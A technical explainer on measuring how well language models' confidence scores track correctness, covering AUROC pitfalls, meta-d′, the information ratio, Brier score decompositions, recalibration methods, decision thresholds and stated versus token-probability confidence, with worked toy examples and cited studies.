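Agreement among four samples is the best source of confidence under linear interpolation and the worst under stepwise interpolation. It also fell from first to last among the four sources available for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agreement can take only a handful of values, so linear interpolation draws most of its curve as straight lines. Token confidence is nearly continuous, so the choice of interpolation makes no difference to it. The public code that Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected for several earlier papers used linear interpolation.

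Stepwise interpolation can understate a model's accuracy between thresholds. Someone who needs Model B to answer 75 questions can take its 50 answers at 99% and 25 of the others at random, and would expect 54 of the 75 to be right, or 72%. The stepwise curve gives 60% at that point and the linear curve 78%. Breaking ties at random gives areas of 0.60 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, which seems fairer than either method. But a deployed system usually works with a fixed threshold, so it can't accept only some of the answers that share a confidence value. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold, which took accuracy past 98%, rejected 39.7%.

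### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Suppose that Model C's strong half is all geography and its weak half all tax law, and that it states 96% for every geography answer and 24% for every tax answer. Its overall AUROC is still 0.875. Within each subject, though, every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. The stated confidence separates the easy subject from the hard one but doesn't help a user decide which tax answers to trust.

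Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this effect, which applies to any way of grouping the answers:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups.

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are from the same group. For Model C, 552 of the 2,400 pairs are within a subject, so λ is 0.23. The AUROC is 0.5 within subjects and 0.987 between them, so the overall AUROC is 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.987 = 0.875.

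If each group is a single question and the model answers each question once, λ is 0. Most benchmarks work this way, so their AUROC only compares answers to different questions. Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. In Bulut's example, with 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the text of the answer had an AUROC of 0.873.

Within-question AUROC removes this effect. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, computes AUROC among them, and averages the result over questions. A score that depends only on the question is the same for all its answers, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions answered ten times each. The model gets the first right nine times, and all ten answers get a confidence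 score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over the 20 answers but 0.5 within each question. The gap can be nearly as wide in practice. Bulut rebuilt a published predictor that used signals from the first four tokens of an answer, and its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems.

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no right–wrong pairs, so average within-question AUROC covers only questions of middling difficulty for that model. Zhou and colleagues weight the remaining questions equally. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares answers to questions of equal difficulty and weights each group by its number of right–wrong pairs. Applied to single questions, that rule would give a question with 5 right answers out of 10 (25 pairs) nearly three times the weight of one with 9 out of 10 (9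 pairs).

*Pinocchio* (2026) uses another method to estimate how much of a pooled AUROC comes from difficulty. It keeps the confidence scores fixed, repeatedly shuffles the correctness labels among the answers to each question, and recomputes the AUROC each time. Each question keeps the same number of right answers, so the shuffled AUROC is what a score based only on the question could reach. If we shuffled Model C's labels within each subject, its AUROC would stay at exactly 0.875.

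Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a fourth model gives the same 100 answers, but states 99% confidence when it is right about tax and 98% when it is wrong, and 97% when it is right about geography and 96% when it is wrong. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one within each subject, so its AUROC is 1 in each subject, but its overall AUROC is 0.24. Model C's is 0.5 in each subject and 0.875 overall. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data.

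Whether pooling answers across questions is a fault depends on the decision the confidence is used for. A reviewer with time to check 20 of 100 answers to different questions needs to know which questions are hard, so pooled AUROC is the right measure. For choosing the best of ten answers to one question, only within-question AUROC is relevant. Pooled AUROC is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an outside observer could learn which questions are hard.

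### Why a more accurate model tends to get a higher AUROC

AUROC can also rise just because the task is easier for the model. Suppose the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for such judgements, assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a scale, and that positive sentences produce more on average. The observer answers "positive" if the evidence is above a boundary and "negative" if it is below, and is more confident the farther the evidence is from the boundary. When the task is easy, the two kinds of sentence are far apart on the scale, so the few errors nearly all lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low.

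An ideal observer's confidence uses all the evidence it has. If the observer is right 69% of the time, its confidence will have an AUROC of about 0.66. If an easier task raises its accuracy to 93%, the AUROC will be about 0.90. The AUROC rises because the observer has more evidence to work with, even though it is no better at judging its own answers.

Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is meant to correct for this. It builds on d′, the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of sentence, in standard deviations. d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An observer who labels 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative sentences as positive has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is 1 if confidence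 uses all the evidence behind the answers and lower if some of it is lost.

Servajean and Servajean measured AUROC and M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged the sentiment of sentences, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each task had at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, all below the ideal of 1. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but M-ratio did not.

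In one comparison, Mistral's M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task was higher than DeepSeek's on sentiment, but its AUROC was lower because its task was harder for it. When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed. So AUROC is safer for comparing models on one test, particularly when their accuracies are similar, than for comparing results on different tests. Recent work also disputes that the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and of general over- or underconfidence.

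High accuracy causes a further problem because AUROC can't be calculated without wrong answers. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.5 a small set of invented cases in which it had to tell Alzheimer-type decline from depression. The model made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers, which excluded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the specialist examination questions. When there are only a few errors, AUROC can be calculated but is unreliable. The DeepSeek model in the 99-question trivia test made only nine errors, so each carried a ninth of the weight in its AUROC, and moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would cut the figure by 0.11.

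### Open-ended questions and the information ratio

Meta-d′ needs a choice between two alternatives. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" gives no pair of sentence types to tell apart, so the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′ have no obvious meaning. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still use the method by relabelling the answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but that its assumptions may then fail.

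Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains why this goes wrong. After relabelling, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of his paper used the ratio this way. The ratio ranked his four models almost exactly by a different property, how much more widely confidence varied among wrong answers than among right ones.

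His replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

H is the entropy of the correctness label, which measures in bits how uncertain a person would be about whether a random answer is right. I is the mutual information, the average drop in that uncertainty once the person sees the confidence. With 60 right answers out of 100, H is 0.971 bits. Model A's confidence removes none of this uncertainty, so its ratio I/H is 0. For Models B and C, the remaining uncertainty is 0.242 bits in the strong half and 0.795 in the weak half, an average of 0.519. Their confidence therefore removes 0.452 bits, and the ratio is 0.47. Like AUROC, the ratio is the same for Models B and C.

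The information ratio works for any kind of question, but it is a weaker correction than the M-ratio. Dividing by H adjusts for the share of answers that are right but not for how much evidence the model had, so the ideal observer's ratio would rise from about 0.06 at 69% accuracy to about 0.32 at 93%.

### Four open models and 224,000 answers

Cacioli applied the ratio to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. It answered every question at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its tokens). The four models gave 224,000 answers in total.

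Cacioli used token confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and divided it into eight levels. A finite sample makes the ratio too high, much as noise inflates ECE, so he shuffled the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the average ratio that chance alone produced. These are the results at a temperature of 1, with the first three columns of figures for TriviaQA:

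| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information ratio | Information ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The AUROCs on TriviaQA range from 0.760 to 0.847 and the information ratios from 0.151 to 0.300. The least accurate model has the most informative confidence and the most accurate has the least, but the two models in between do not follow this pattern, and informativeness does not correlate with accuracy on Natural Questions. The paper calls Gemma 2 the least informative model on both sets of questions, although Mistral is lowest on Natural Questions in its own figures. The information ratio and AUROC rank the models identically on both sets, so the correction did not change the order in this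 study.

For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology. In Gemma 2, the ratio was 0.079 for science and technology and 0.275 for popular culture. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but left the ratio nearly unchanged in three of them.

If each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3 base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3 instruct, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was the most accurate model when answering every question but came second to Llama-3 instruct when answering half. The gains followed the order of the information ratios exactly, but four models have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match is not strong evidence of a general rule.

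### Wrong correctness labels

The previous version of Cacioli's paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception across the four models. Mistral was the least accurate and had the highest ratio, 0.328. The pattern disappeared when Cacioli corrected the program that graded the answers.

That program accepted an answer if it matched an entry in a list of accepted answers exactly or was spelled almost the same way. It often rejected longer answers that contained an accepted one, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" where the list has "Canberra". Cacioli compared its marks with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models wrote much longer answers than others. The corrected program also accepts an answer that contains an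 accepted one word for word, which raised its agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86.

Mistral's answers and its confidence in them stayed the same, but on the new labels its accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%. Its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and its information ratio fell from 0.328 to 0.206, moving from first place to third.

The effect of a marking error depends on the confidence of the answers it affects. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 12 of Model B's 60 right answers. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, the AUROC falls from 0.875 to about 0.79, because the answers marked right and wrong become more alike in confidence. If all 12 were given at 90% confidence, it rises to 0.98, since every answer at that level now counts as wrong. If all 12 were given at 99%, it falls to 0.74. Mistral's AUROC was too high on the old labels, which suggests that the right answers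 the program missed mostly had low confidence.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that marking errors systematically favour one confidence score over another when they share a cause with the score. Errors unrelated to the score may pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't have this effect. The clearest example of a shared cause is answer length. The product of token probabilities penalises long answers, and so do many marking programs that count shared words, so the score and the marks agree even when a long answer is right.

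Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores under seven methods of marking answers, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed with the marking method. Answer length, used as a confidence score, did well under methods based on shared words or similar meaning but came last when another language model marked the answers. Language-model judges agreed more closely than the other methods with human annotators, who marked 450 answers.

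Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the judge and checking it against human judgements. They add that a judge can share biases with the score it helps to test, especially if the same model produces the score and judges the answers. Stated confidence may have its own form of this problem, for example if a confident writing style raises both the number a model states and the mark the judge gives.

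Corrected labels still contain errors. Human judges checked a further 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of those the improved program still rejected were right. This rate differed by a factor of 2.4 between models, and Cacioli advises caution about any close ranking of models based on his figures. Multiple-choice questions and numerical answers avoid most of these marking errors, but marking free text by program can introduce errors larger than the differences in AUROC that papers report.

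## What does the Brier score show, and which fault can be corrected afterwards?

ECE gives Models A and C the same mark, 0, and AUROC gives Models B and C the same mark, 0.875. The Brier score tells all three apart because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and the correctness label:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i and z_i is its label, 1 or 0. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Each of Model A's 60 right answers contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of its 40 wrong ones contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so its score, the average, is 0.240. Model B scores 0.329 and Model C scores 0.110. Model B scores worst, although it ranks its answers far better than Model A does, because its 38 errors at 90% confidence contribute 0.81 each and account for 0.308 of its score.

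The Brier score rewards a model for stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected squared difference is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c = p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. ECE lacks this property. Model C, which correctly states 96% and 24%, would have the same ECE if it stated 60% for everything, but its Brier score would rise from 0.110 to 0.240. Bröcker (2008) recounts in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s thought of such scores as a reward system for getting human experts to give their judgements as probabilities.

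### Murphy's decomposition, step by step

Take all the answers at one confidence level c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average squared difference is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which simplifies to

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The term (c − a)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at that level. The term a(1 − a) is the variance of the labels there, and it would remain even if the stated confidence equalled the accuracy. For Model B's answers at 90%, a is 0.24, so the two terms are 0.436 and 0.182.

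Averaging over all the levels, with each level weighted by its share w of the answers, gives the Brier score as Σ w(c − a)² + Σ w a(1 − a). This is the two-part split that Sanders published in 1963. Murphy's step in 1973, as Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, explains it, was to apply the law of total variance to the leftover variance Σ w a(1 − a). If ā is the overall accuracy, the variance of all the labels together is ā(1 − ā). It equals the average variance within levels plus the variance of accuracy between levels, Σ w(a − ā)². Substituting this gives

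Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā),

or calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0.218 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.329 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.110 |

Model B's row appears to be off by 0.001 because of rounding. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so it is the same for all three models. Resolution depends on how the confidence levels divide the answers, not on the numbers attached to those levels, so Models B and C have the same resolution.

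A model that always states its overall accuracy, as Model A does, has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, therefore calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below the uncertainty, which requires resolution to exceed calibration error. Model B does not meet this condition, and neither does a forecaster in Siegert's example, who predicts six equally common kinds of event. The forecaster states the exact chance for five of them, from 5% to 45%, but states 100% for the sixth, which happens 55% of the time. The calibration error is 0.034 and the resolution 0.029, so this one error makes the forecasts score worse than always stating the overall rate of 30%.

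### Reading a Brier score

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* mistakenly describes lower values as a sign of better calibration. Suppose a new model states 99% and 40% where Model C states 96% and 24%. The new model is overconfident at both levels, with an ECE of 0.095, yet its Brier score is 0.124, about half that of the perfectly calibrated Model A.

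Brier scores from tests with different accuracy are not comparable, because uncertainty changes with accuracy, from 0.25 when half the answers are right to 0.0475 when 95% are. *ConfidenceBench* gives a baseline of 0.1875 for a model that guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% each time. That is lower, and so better, than Model A's 0.240, even though Model A gets 60% of its answers right and the guesser only 25%. A common remedy is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty. It is 0 for Model A, −0.37 for Model B and 0.54 for Model C.

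Comparing two models on the same questions removes the effect of differences in question difficulty. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, does this by subtracting one model's squared error from the other's on each question that both answered. It leaves out questions where either model's answer was unreadable, because filling the gaps with 0.5 or an average would bias the result. In forecasting, both models are scored against the same outcome. When each model rates its own answers, one may be right where the other is wrong, so even a paired difference mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence.

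The decomposition is exact only if every answer in a group has the same confidence. In the earlier cancellation example, 50 answers have 91% confidence and all are right, while 50 have 99% confidence and 45 of them are right. The Brier score is 0.0531. If all 100 answers go in one bin, calibration error and resolution are both 0 and uncertainty is 0.0475, which leaves 0.0056 unexplained. The two components that Stephenson and colleagues add make up this remainder. Within the bin, they measure the variance of confidence (0.0016) and how confidence and correctness vary together (0.0040). Grouping by stated value leaves no remainder, because calibration error (0.0081) minus resolution (0.0025) plus uncertainty (0.0475) equals 0.0531.

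Sampling noise distorts calibration error and resolution more than it distorts the Brier score. With many small groups, noise inflates calibration error, as it does ECE, and inflates resolution by nearly the same amount, so the two errors largely cancel in the Brier score. Siegert gives corrected estimators, but they can't remove the bias completely and may produce a negative calibration error.

Another decomposition, which Yates published in 1982, uses only the averages, variances and covariance of confidence and labels, so it needs no groups. Hebling Vieira rearranges it into three terms that can't be negative: a mismatch between the two standard deviations, a shortfall in correlation, and the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy. They are 0.198, 0.012 and 0.119 for Model B, and 0.017, 0.094 and 0 for Model C. These terms are easy to compute, but they don't separate calibration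 from discrimination. Models B and C rank their answers identically, yet the correlation shortfall is about eight times as large for Model C, because it grows with the spread of the stated confidences.

### Low resolution in language models

Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 11 models on ten sets of questions with 17 ways of asking for confidence, and used the exact decomposition of Stephenson and colleagues. Resolution was generally low because most models kept their stated confidence within a narrow range. One prompt asked for a probability, listed sources of uncertainty to consider and gave five examples. With this prompt, the larger models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, but resolution rose only marginally. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were right more often,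 which brought their accuracy closer to their already high confidence.

Yang and colleagues also use the variance of the stated numbers to measure how informative they are. In a perfectly calibrated model this variance equals resolution, and for Model C both are 0.130. Model B has the same resolution but a variance of only 0.002, so variance can badly understate how informative an overconfident model's numbers are.

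Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, decomposed the Brier scores of several kinds of confidence for the same small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked it to find an answer in a supplied passage, and got 81% right. These are four of the rows, including a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations):

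| Source of confidence | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Token confidence | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Always the overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The stated confidence is close to Model A. Its ECE is among the lowest, but it has so little resolution that its Brier score is barely better than the constant's. The probe has a fault like Model B's, except that it is underconfident. Its calibration error cancels its resolution, so its Brier score is about the same as that of the constant, which carries no information. These results come from a single small model, and larger models may well state more informative confidence.

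*Beyond Confidence* (2026) applied Murphy's decomposition to models' ratings of their ability and effort as well as their confidence. Effort ratings had the lowest ECE for every model and were the only ones to use the whole scale. Using the whole scale makes high resolution possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the ratings may be unrelated to which answers are right.

### Recalibration turns Model B into Model C

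Calibration error can be corrected afterwards, but low resolution can't be corrected from the confidence numbers alone. Bröcker proved that the best expected score obtainable from a given set of confidence numbers comes from replacing each number with the true accuracy of the answers that receive it. For Model B, this means replacing 99% with 96% and 90% with 24%, which produces Model C. Its score of 0.110 is the best possible using only Model B's numbers. Model A's 60% already matches its accuracy, so its score stays at 0.240. Separating Model A's more accurate answers from its less accurate ones requires new information, such as the text of the question or the model's activations.

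In practice, nobody knows the true accuracies, so developers estimate them from labelled answers. Recalibration fits a rule to these answers and applies it to new ones. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence level with its pooled accuracy in the isotonic reliability diagram. Fitted on the 100 example answers, it turns Model B into Model C exactly.

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. It divides the log-odds of the confidence, ln(c/(1 − c)), by T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50% but can't move one across it. Fitted to Model B in the usual way, by minimising the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), T is about 3.8, which turns 99% into 77% and 90% into 64%. The model is now underconfident on the strong half, at 77%, and still far too confident on the weak half, at 64%, where only 24% of answers are right.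 The Brier score falls to 0.209, which is better than Model A's but much worse than Model C's.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter. It multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant, so it can move confidences across 50%. A slope of 1.81 and a constant of −5.12 turn Model B's confidences into Model C's. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to all their confidence scores, which brought every ECE down to 0.02 or less. The probe's Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.15. With the calibration errors nearly gone, the ranking by Brier score matched the ranking by resolution.

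These rules normally keep the confidence values in the same order, so AUROC hardly changes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. On trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 while AUROC stayed at 0.825.

### Labelled answers and new kinds of question

The labelled answers must resemble the ones the model will give in use, and developers have to test the correction rule on different answers from those they fitted it on. If they test isotonic regression on the same answers, its ECE, grouped by output value, is 0 by construction. A rule that divides the confidence scale more finely needs more labelled answers. If 12 of 50 answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, the estimated accuracy of 24% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and 500 answers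 would reduce this to 2 points. Platt scaling needs less data because it fits two numbers however many confidence levels the model uses, but it assumes a particular shape for the correction.

Xi and colleagues show that a correction fitted on one dataset can work badly on others. They fitted isotonic regression on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time, and applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions, where the model was right 26% of the time on average. ECE on those sets fell from 0.542 to 0.274, which was still about twenty times the ECE that remained on TriviaQA. Platt scaling did slightly worse, at 0.294. The average Brier score fell from 0.468 to 0.236, but using the model's overall accuracy on each set as the confidence for every answer in it would have scored better, at about 0.17.

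The rule fails because it is based on how often the model was right on trivia when it stated a given number. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the same model was right only 7% of the time and still stated high confidence. The rule adjusts a stated 95 the same way for both kinds of question. Fresh labels from the new questions would correct the level again, but only after someone notices the change. Alves and Vermeersch recommend continuing to check a share of the high-confidence answers after a system goes into use.

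### Answering only above 80%

Suppose a system delivers an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 80%, and sends the remaining questions to a person. Model A always states 60% confidence, so the system delivers none of its answers. It delivers all 100 of Model B's answers, of which 40 are wrong, and 50 of Model C's, of which 2 are wrong.

A threshold implies a view of what errors cost. If a right answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0, answering at a confidence of exactly t breaks even when a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). At 80% a wrong answer costs 4, at 50% it costs 1, and at 95% it costs 19. The total value of the three models' answers is then:

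| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | −100 | 40 |
| 95% | 19 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At a threshold of 80%, Model B is worse than having no model. At 95% it matches Model C, because the threshold happens to fall between Model B's two confidence levels. A user could get Model C's results from Model B at any threshold by choosing the cut-off from labelled answers instead of reading the stated confidence as a probability, which is a form of recalibration.

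*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of people judging images of blood cells, points out that equal resolution doesn't guarantee equally good decisions. A calibrated model could give the same 100 answers but state 82% for 73 of them, 60 of which are right, and 0% for the other 27, all wrong. Its resolution would be 0.133, almost the same as Model C's. At a threshold of 50%, this model is worth 47 and Model C is worth 46, but at 80% it is worth 8 and Model C is worth 40. At 95% it answers nothing.

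Stated confidence can fail even when the user chooses the threshold using the correct labels. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, no threshold on Gemma's stated confidence selected a set of answers that was 90% correct, so no answers could be automated at that target. Gemma used only eight different confidence values, and wrong answers were common even at the highest. A threshold on token confidence allowed 71.8% of the answers to be automated.

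The confidence threshold for answering is best applied outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that several frontier models changed neither their stated confidence nor their decisions to answer or abstain. The penalty doesn't affect the probability of being right, so stated confidence should stay the same, but a model should abstain more often as the penalty rises. Software can make that adjustment by comparing the stated confidence with a threshold that depends on the penalty, provided that the confidence is calibrated.

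### A score for the decision to answer

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the value of these decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, use the same costs as in the table above. A model that states s answers at every threshold up to s, so a right answer earns 1 at each of them and s in total. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each, and adding up those losses from 0 to s gives

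s + ln(1 − s),

which is never positive. The BAS is the average over all answers. It can't exceed 1, it is 0 for a model that never answers, and it has no lower limit. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, its expected value is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so BAS is strictly proper like the Brier score.

Model C has a BAS of 0.43, Model A 0.23 and Model B −0.02, the same order as their Brier scores. The two measures are closely related. If a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the break-even threshold is still t, and the Brier score equals accuracy minus 2U, where U is the average result over all thresholds. The Brier score therefore also averages decisions over thresholds, but it caps the penalty for any error at 1. The penalty in BAS has no limit, which suits uses where a confident error could be disastrous.

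Models with similar ECE can have very different BAS scores when one makes more of its errors at very high confidence. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on medical exam questions, competition mathematics and SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama stated close to 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers.

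This sensitivity is also a weakness. A wrong answer scores −3.6 at 99% confidence, −5.9 at 99.9% and minus infinity at 100%. A program must therefore replace 100% with a slightly lower number, and models state 100% so often that the choice of number can decide the result. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate software agents, warns that a single failure with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. In tests by Wu and colleagues, BAS was highly correlated with the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), an older proper score with the same kind of penalty.

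Wu and colleagues improved BAS on SimpleQA in two ways. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25 without labelled data, while accuracy and the risk-coverage curve hardly changed. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate labelled answers, raised the score to 0.024 and cut ECE from 68.1% to 1.5%. But Llama answered only 19.4% of the questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence every time would have given it a BAS of 0.020. The other four recalibrated models also scored within 0.01 of what a constant confidence would give, so all five are in much the same position as Model A.

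## Are stated confidences better or worse than token probabilities?

Neither score is better in general, and small details in how researchers compute token confidence can change which one looks better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two on identical answers from open models. Token confidence discriminated better than stated confidence when computed under the prompt that had produced the answer, and worse when computed after the question alone. Discrimination matters more than calibration in this comparison because recalibration can correct the level of either score.

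### Four ways to get a confidence score

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra". Its token confidence is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in that word, usually as the length-normalized probability (the T-th root of the product of the T token probabilities). A program can also append "Canberra" to any other text and have the model compute the probability of the same tokens there. The token confidence of an answer therefore depends on the text before it.

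P(True) also uses token probabilities, but takes them from the model's judgement of an answer rather than from the answer itself. Researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Getting a stated confidence from a model doesn't require access to its token probabilities. Kim and Kang used a widely copied prompt in which the model gives its best guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the guess is to be right.

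Confidence can also be measured from hedging words, which again requires only the model's text. The model answers in ordinary language, and a second model rates how sure the answer sounds from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick as the rater and gave it examples, such as 0.8 for an answer that begins "I think" and 0 for one that begins "I don't know". They tested it on short sentences saying that someone believes an event is "highly likely", "doubtful" and so on, and its ratings rose with how likely the phrase made the event sound. They did not check its ratings on a large scale.

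### Right answers with many phrasings

Token confidence can be low for a right answer because the model splits probability among different phrasings of it, which researchers call surface form competition. Suppose the model would reply "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 15% and "Sydney" 5%. It would be right 95% of the time, but the probability of the reply "Canberra" is only 0.5. Taking the T-th root corrects for the length of a reply but doesn't add up the different phrasings. P(True) and stated confidence should avoid this problem.

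Translation is an extreme case, since most sentences have many good translations. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, on translations from English into five languages. Human annotators had marked the errors in these translations. The researchers also showed each model its own translation, without saying where it came from, and asked how confident it was in each word.

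The stated ratings had no clear advantage over token probabilities. When the models gave a number for each word, ECE averaged 0.26 for Aya and 0.24 for Llama, against 0.15 and 0.10 for token probability. When they chose among six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain", ECE fell to 0.12 and 0.09. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had the lowest ECE for both models (0.06 and 0.05). All the methods found wrong words better than chance, but none did it well. Marashian and colleagues found little or no correlation between the stated and internal scores, so combining the two might work better than using either alone.

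### Why the early studies disagreed

The first comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and reached different conclusions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had models propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability they gave to that answer being true. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that agreement among several sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence on less common questions.

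According to Kim and Kang's review, these studies compared stated confidence with different scores. Tian's team had no access to token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched. Xiong's team also counted matching answers, but sampled five, under a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step and state its confidence. Ni's team averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens under a prompt that also asked the model to mark its answer as certain or uncertain. The studies also used different models and questions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

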